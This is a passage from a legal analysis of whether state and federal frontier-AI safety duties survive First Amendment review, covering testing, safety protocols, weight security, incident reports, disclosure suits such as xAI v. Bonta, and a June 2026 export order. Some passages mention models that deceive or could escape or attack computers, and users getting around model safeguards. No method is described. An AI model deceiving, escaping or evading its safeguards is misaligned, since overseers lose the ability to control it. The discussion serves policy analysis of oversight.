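Much therefore depends on what a bad score leads to. Lawfare's 2024 article on California's vetoed SB 1047 describes a hypothetical regulation requiring experts to try to make a model design a new bioweapon. If the model complied, the developer would have to stop users from making such requests or shelve the model. A court would have to classify that consequence as well as the test. Under the three enacted state laws, the developer's own framework determines what follows from a result, so a challenger would struggle to identify any speech that the testing duty itself restricts.

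The duty would probably meet the third requirement even for questions about weapons. Tests for intrusion and escape are easier to defend, because nobody has to judge what an answer would teach a reader.

### Writing a protocol and following it

A protocol duty regulates two acts. Writing a safety plan is speech, and following it mostly is not.

The state wants a written plan so that a company thinks about a disaster before it happens. Federal law makes chemical plants prepare accident plans for the same reason, and few people would call that censorship. But the required contents of the plan matter. Frazier (2026), in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*, warns that regulating the contents of the documents in which developers set out their models' values runs into the First Amendment. A law dictating a model's values would be very hard to defend. The framework in SB 53 is closer to an accident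 plan, since it covers thresholds, mitigations and security, not the developer's view of a good life. The two kinds of document can overlap, though, because training a model to refuse certain requests is both a mitigation and a choice about its values.

When the state makes a developer follow its own plan, it enforces a commitment the developer chose to make. Courts have some precedent for treating such enforcement leniently. In *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991), two newspapers named a source after promising not to. The Supreme Court held that the First Amendment did not prevent him from suing, partly because the newspapers had restricted themselves. A state could make the same argument about a developer that promised to filter answers about pathogens and then switched the filter off to save money.

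The analogy is imperfect because the rule in *Cohen* applied to anyone who broke a promise, and no statute had required the newspapers to make one. SB 53 applies to only a handful of companies and requires each to make commitments.

Even so, a protocol that a developer writes for itself is much safer constitutionally than a standard for outputs. Suppose a second law barred frontier models from giving expert-level assistance with a chemical weapon. The legislature itself would then have defined which answers are unlawful, and officials would have to judge each disputed answer against that definition, which would raise all the same problems as recipes do.

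If developers write their own protocols, one developer could block detailed answers about pathogens for everyone, another could give them to biologists who prove their credentials, and a third could answer more freely but monitor accounts for signs of an attack. A legislature trying to suppress a particular text would be unlikely to leave companies that choice, so the flexibility is good evidence that the law has a different purpose.

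A sceptical judge might find that developers have less choice than they appear to. A plan that offered no protection against weapons advice would probably interest the attorney general, and if every developer adopted much the same filter, the state might seem to have imposed it. The judge might then ask whether the legislature had simply got companies to write the content rule for it. That argument should be strongest if officials privately tell developers what their plans must block, and weakest if they only check whether developers have followed their plans.

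A flexible law is constitutionally safer, but it protects the public only as well as the developers' plans do. A state that wants to guarantee a minimum level of protection has to write that minimum into the law. It could do so with fairly little constitutional risk for machine conduct, for example by requiring safeguards against a model entering other people's computers without permission. The risk is higher when the minimum concerns what a model tells a person.

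### Securing weights

A duty to secure weights regulates how developers handle a file. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they protect *unreleased* weights from theft, and a company that wants to keep its weights secret loses no opportunity to speak by securing them. The state's interest in preventing theft doesn't depend on anything the thief might say. Among the duties in frontier AI laws, this is about the closest to the ban on destroying draft cards in *O'Brien*, and it should easily satisfy the third requirement.

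A serious objection arises only when a law stops a willing developer from publishing. One Lawfare article concedes that SB 1047 would have restricted some open releases, since a developer probably could not meet the bill's requirements once the weights were public. It treats weights as functional rather than expressive. Another Lawfare article argues that large language models are models of expressive activity and so have a claim to be treated as "pure speech", which would subject laws restricting them to strict scrutiny, but it admits that this is contestable.

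Even if weights are speech, whether a restriction on them meets the third requirement depends on why the state imposes it. If the state fears that an openly available model will attack computers by itself, its interest is in the file's function, as Congress's was in the DVD case. If it fears only that people will ask the model for recipes, restricting the file raises the same problem as restricting the recipes. SB 1047 covered both kinds of danger, so California could have argued that it would have restricted the same weights for the first, neutral reason alone.

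A good purpose also does not make up for a bad procedure. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech but recommends building First Amendment protections into any system that licenses them. The history of *Bernstein* supports that advice. According to Lawfare, the State Department used its licensing power over encryption code to refuse permission for the academic paper describing the code, as well as for the code itself.

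### Reporting incidents

An incident-reporting duty requires a developer to tell a state agency what has gone wrong so that the agency can respond, as it would to a chemical spill. The duty does not stop the developer from saying anything else. A challenger's best argument is that some reports require judgement. Under SB 53, a developer must decide whether a model's deception shows "materially increased" catastrophic risk, and must use the state's category even if it thinks the whole idea of catastrophic risk is exaggerated.

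The interest in a quick response is plainly unrelated to suppression, but *O'Brien* is an awkward test because it governs laws that burden speech while aiming at something else, and a reporting law requires speech directly. Courts are more likely to draw on their decisions about business disclosures. In *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025), the Ninth Circuit acknowledged that tests developed for advertising fit badly when applied to reports that companies must file by law, but it treated such reports as commercial speech anyway. That should help states defend incident-reporting requirements, since the reports are mostly factual and go to an agency that can act on them.

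### Adding safeguards or withholding a model

Deployment duties are the hardest to classify and burden expression the most. A ban on release blocks all of a model's answers, including the many that have nothing to do with weapons, while a filter blocks only some. None of the enacted laws expressly contains such a ban, but two earlier texts came close.

As Lawfare described SB 1047 while it was still before the legislature, a developer could certify that it had reasonably excluded the possibility of extremely hazardous capabilities, such as enabling a biological weapon that could cause mass casualties. Otherwise, it had to take precautions against people using the model in those ways. The original version of the RAISE Act more bluntly banned the release of a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm.

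New York could have argued that its ban did not mention speech. The same wording covered a model that might shut down a hospital and one that might teach somebody to grow anthrax, as a product-safety law covers both faulty brakes and faulty airbags. The developer could also have chosen how to reduce the risk and then released the model.

But whether the ban was related to expression would depend on why it applied to a particular model. If examiners found that a model would attack computers on its own, the state's interest in withholding it would be unrelated to expression. If they found only that it gave expert advice about anthrax, the state would be withholding it because of what it would tell people. A challenger could cite Lawfare's own description of SB 1047, according to which the bill would forbid the release of a model that users could easily induce to "output detailed instructions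 for making a bioweapon".

Lawfare's fallback argument is that such outputs almost certainly belong to categories of speech the Supreme Court lets governments restrict, such as speech integral to crime or speech that materially assists foreign terrorists. That may help a law survive, but it does little to show that the law meets the third requirement, because the Court refused to apply *O'Brien* to the material-support law even though it upheld that law.

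For dangerous advice, a court that treats outputs as protected speech would probably apply strict scrutiny to both texts. Lawfare pointed out in 2024 that no method reliably prevented users from getting around a model's safeguards. If a state could show that this was still true of a particular model, it could still argue that nothing less restrictive than withholding the model would work, which is close to what strict scrutiny requires. If a filter did work, SB 1047's option of taking precautions would look narrowly tailored, but a complete ban would look excessive.

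Enforcement could also change what a court thinks a deployment duty is for. Lawfare discusses a hypothetical in which California rejects every developer's safety certification without reading it, or sets standards that nobody could meet. It concludes that such rules would fit the bill's purpose too poorly to be upheld. They would also lead a judge to question whether the purpose was safety.

### Why duties to publish follow other rules

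The state laws also make developers publish their frameworks and summaries of their risk assessments. *O'Brien* is of little use for judging these duties. A state that orders a company to post a report on its website is dictating some of what the company says. This burden on speech is deliberate rather than incidental, though it suppresses nothing, and courts have separate rules for compelled speech.

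*First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) sets out three standards. A law that compels speech normally receives strict scrutiny, because it dictates content. If the speech is commercial, a court may instead apply the intermediate test from *Central Hudson* (1980), under which the law must directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary. The most lenient test, from *Zauderer* (1985), covers disclosures that are "purely factual and uncontroversial", and most laws that qualify for it survive.

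The choice between these standards is the main issue in *xAI v. Bonta*. California's AB 2013 requires developers to post a "high-level summary" of the data used to train the generative AI systems they offer to Californians. The summary must cover twelve topics, including the data's sources and whether it contains copyrighted or personal information. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued before the law took effect on January 1, 2026. *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) reports that xAI claimed the law both took its trade secrets and compelled its speech. OpenAI and Anthropic did not sue and had already posted their summaries.

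On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reprints much of the order. Bernal held that the summaries were probably commercial speech, since they help people decide which model to use. He was inclined to think them factual and uncontroversial enough for *Zauderer*, but he applied *Central Hudson* because the Supreme Court has rarely used *Zauderer* outside rules on misleading advertising. He wrote that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility" of winning under *Central Hudson*, but not the likelihood that an injunction requires. Later evidence might show that the summaries were of little use to consumers or that California had asked for more than it needed.

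Bernal also had to decide what the law was for. xAI argued that California wanted to remove bias from training data and so influence what models say, citing a passage about "implicit and explicit biases" in a legislative analysis. Bernal replied that the words came from the California Labor Federation, which supported the bill, and that nothing in the statute indicated a plan to censor models. He added that some consumers might well choose a model for its politics and were entitled to do so.

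The court took much the same approach to motive as *O'Brien*, although *O'Brien* did not govern the case. That approach should help California if a challenger to SB 53 quotes the passages on propaganda in the bill's committee analyses. It will help less than it did with AB 2013, because committee staff wrote the SB 53 passages themselves.

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes its brief, filed in July, which argues for a relaxed standard when a law helps accurate information about products reach the public. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), filed the same day with 28 scholars and civil society groups, compares the summaries to an ingredient label and asks the court to use *Zauderer*. On November 18 xAI asked the Ninth Circuit to reverse Bernal's ruling. The court had published no decision by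 November 28, as Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reported.

The appeal matters for SB 53 because that law's publication duties are less like an ingredient label. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked a California law that made social media companies report on how they handled categories such as hate speech and misinformation, but the court suggested that a state could require them to post their existing policies. Publishing a safety framework resembles posting an existing policy. Summarizing catastrophic-risk assessments may look more like the duty in another law the Ninth Circuit blocked, which required online businesses to "opine on and mitigate" the risk of children seeing harmful content.

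California could reply that a developer reporting its own test results is not judging anybody's speech. But the Ninth Circuit has also struck down cancer warnings because scientists disagreed about the risk, and experts disagree about catastrophic risks from AI too. Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislatures to ask for facts rather than judgements. A Ninth Circuit ruling in November 2026 fits that advice. The court let California require companies to report emissions from their own operations and purchased energy, but temporarily blocked it from requiring reports on indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*.

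### Laws about what outputs contain

xAI has also challenged two state laws that are more directly concerned with what AI systems produce. They are useful comparisons because frontier safety laws mostly avoid such rules.

Minnesota banned AI "nudification", which it defined as altering a picture to add a realistic "intimate part" that the original did not show. The law took effect on August 1, 2026, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI sued on July 27, arguing that the law was a content-based restriction on speech and was too broad (AI Challenge Watch, *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, 2026). Minnesota answered that it had narrowly tailored the law to curb nonconsensual sexual images (Deccan Chronicle, *Elon Musk’s xAI loses Court Bid To Block Minnesota's AI ‘Nudification’ Ban*, 2026). The Justice Department backed xAI.

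On September 4, Judge Donovan Frank refused to block Minnesota's "nudification" ban. *Musk's company loses fight on 'nudification' ban* (Klasfeld, 2026) quotes him calling the ban "a direct response to the unique harms stemming from the new technology" and noting that xAI did not dispute the state's interest in curbing the images. But he ruled against xAI mainly because it had waited nearly three months after the law's passage to sue and had not shown irreparable harm. On October 2, a federal appeals court temporarily blocked the ban (MPR News, *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit*, 2026). A temporary block is not a final ruling that a law is unconstitutional, so neither order settles which standard applies.

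Minnesota has a weak case on the third *O'Brien* requirement, that the state's interest be unrelated to the suppression of free expression. Applying its law requires looking at what a picture depicts, and much of the harm to the person in the picture comes from other people seeing it. Narrow tailoring is the better defence, because the state can use it without denying that the content matters. The state's interest may be strong enough to justify the law even if it is related to expression. A ban on AI answers that help people make weapons would face much the same difficulty with the third requirement, but a law that only required developers to test for such answers would not.

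Colorado's 2024 discrimination law is harder to classify. It required developers of "high-risk" AI systems to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending. xAI challenged it as a restriction on speech, and the Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. No court appears to have decided whether the law satisfies the First Amendment.

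Colorado's best argument would be that someone who loses a job because a program ranked her unfairly suffers a harm that doesn't depend on anyone's opinions. An employer usually can't excuse discriminatory hiring by saying he announced the decision in words. The argument is good for a system that sorts applications but much weaker for a general chatbot, where avoiding discriminatory results could mean changing what the model says about contested subjects. The law also exempted efforts to increase diversity or redress past discrimination, which would let a challenger argue that Colorado was taking sides. Nothing in SB 53 gives a challenger such an easy argument about viewpoint.

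### The June 2026 federal order

The federal government's most drastic action against frontier models came with far less of a public record than state legislation, for which legislatures publish findings, analyses and votes. On June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic requiring it to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere, access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic could not screen out foreign users on short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

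The letter cited a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia and other countries of concern would use the models. According to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), officials also told Anthropic that users could get around a safeguard meant to stop Fable 5 from finding software vulnerabilities. Anthropic said the method had found only minor flaws, which other public models could also find. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the department exempted some trusted users of Mythos 5 on June 26 and lifted the restrictions on both models on June 30.

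On its face, this interest looks much like the one in the encryption cases. If a foreign spy agency used Fable 5 to break into American computers, the harm would not depend on anyone understanding the model's output. Mayer Brown thinks the order may have been aimed at the models' "offensive output capabilities" rather than at AI models generally. If those outputs were working exploits and not just explanations of software flaws, the government would have a good argument that it was concerned with their function.

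The order's scope was a poor match for its stated reason. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* observes that Commerce cited a rule about military intelligence in particular countries but restricted foreign nationals from every country, and did not specify which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. An Anthropic customer sued on June 23, arguing among other things that the models' outputs were "informational materials" of a kind Congress has protected from some sanctions. Commerce then withdrew the restrictions, which may have left a court little to decide.

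Other evidence of purpose is thin or comes from unnamed people. The government did not publish the letter, though Bloomberg obtained and published it four days later. Anthropic said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. In July, a Commerce official told Congress that the order had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to (S&P Global, 2026). In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, an unnamed official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" and a loss of trust.

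The system that followed is no more open. A June executive order had promised a voluntary framework for cooperation on new models and disclaimed any licensing requirement. Four months later, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) described the result as a de facto licensing system and noted that the administration had still not published the framework. Outsiders could not tell which models the framework covered or even who had access to it. An earlier article by Conner, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026), said it was easy to imagine officials secretly demanding changes to a model's content as a condition of release. The article offers no evidence that this has happened, though secrecy would make such demands very hard to discover.

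A court reviewing such an order would first compare the stated reason with what the order does, then ask the government for its internal record. A ruling in a separate dispute shows one possible outcome. In February and March 2026, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and cut it off from federal work. The company had refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, and had said so publicly. In August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) held that this was unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's speech.

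The government set out its whole rationale in a four-page memorandum, which it wrote after two of the three challenged actions. The judge found that the officials' conduct was inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage. They had acted the day after Anthropic's chief executive publicly criticised their position, and their announcements attacked the company's "rhetoric" and "ideology". A few days earlier they had threatened to declare the company *essential* to national security, and they kept negotiating with it afterwards. The measures also reached far beyond military systems, to agencies with no role in national security.

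Courts can look further into motive in this inquiry than *O'Brien* allows, for two reasons. First, courts in retaliation cases ask directly whether protected speech was a substantial reason for what officials did, and if so, the government must prove that it would have done the same anyway. Second, the concern in *O'Brien* about guessing the motives of hundreds of legislators hardly applies to a letter signed by one cabinet secretary.

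The June order would be easier for the government to defend than the supply-chain designation. It followed a specific report about a safeguard, the published letter relied on security, not ideology, and Commerce lifted the restrictions within three weeks. In its August ruling, the court distinguished a Ninth Circuit case in which a presidential order had a legitimate basis in national security and no retaliatory language. But Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that nobody had explained why Commerce singled out Anthropic, and that some people suspected a connection with the earlier dispute. The unnamed official's complaint about lost trust would not help the government, which had also relied on "trust" to defend the designation.

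A judge would probably accept that keeping hacking tools from foreign spies is unrelated to suppressing expression. Whether that was the government's real reason is a factual question, and it is harder for anyone, including the government's own lawyers, to prove that it was if the government publishes almost nothing.

### Likely results

The results below are legal analysis rather than court holdings. They assume that a court would give a model's outputs at least some First Amendment protection. The confidence levels are rough judgements about how closely the existing cases fit.

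| Duty | Likely result | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Testing for intrusion or escape | Unrelated to suppressing expression | High |
| Testing for weapons advice, with no automatic bar on release | Unrelated | Medium |
| Writing a safety protocol | Compelled-speech rules; probably valid if the developer chooses the substance | Medium |
| Following a self-written protocol | Unrelated, with more doubt about filters on text | Medium |
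| Securing unreleased weights | Unrelated | High |
| Barring open release of weights | Unrelated if the danger is autonomous attack; doubtful if it is only weapons advice | Low |
| Reporting incidents to the state | Compelled-speech rules; probably valid | Medium |
| Adding safeguards or withholding a model because of autonomous attack or escape | Unrelated | Medium to high |
| Adding safeguards or withholding a model because of weapons advice to people | Related to expression; strict scrutiny | Medium |
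| Meeting a state standard for what outputs may tell people | Related to expression; strict scrutiny unless the speech is unprotected | Medium to high |
| Publishing a safety framework | Compelled-speech rules; probably valid as commercial speech | Medium |
| Publishing summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments | Compelled-speech rules; standard of review uncertain | Low |
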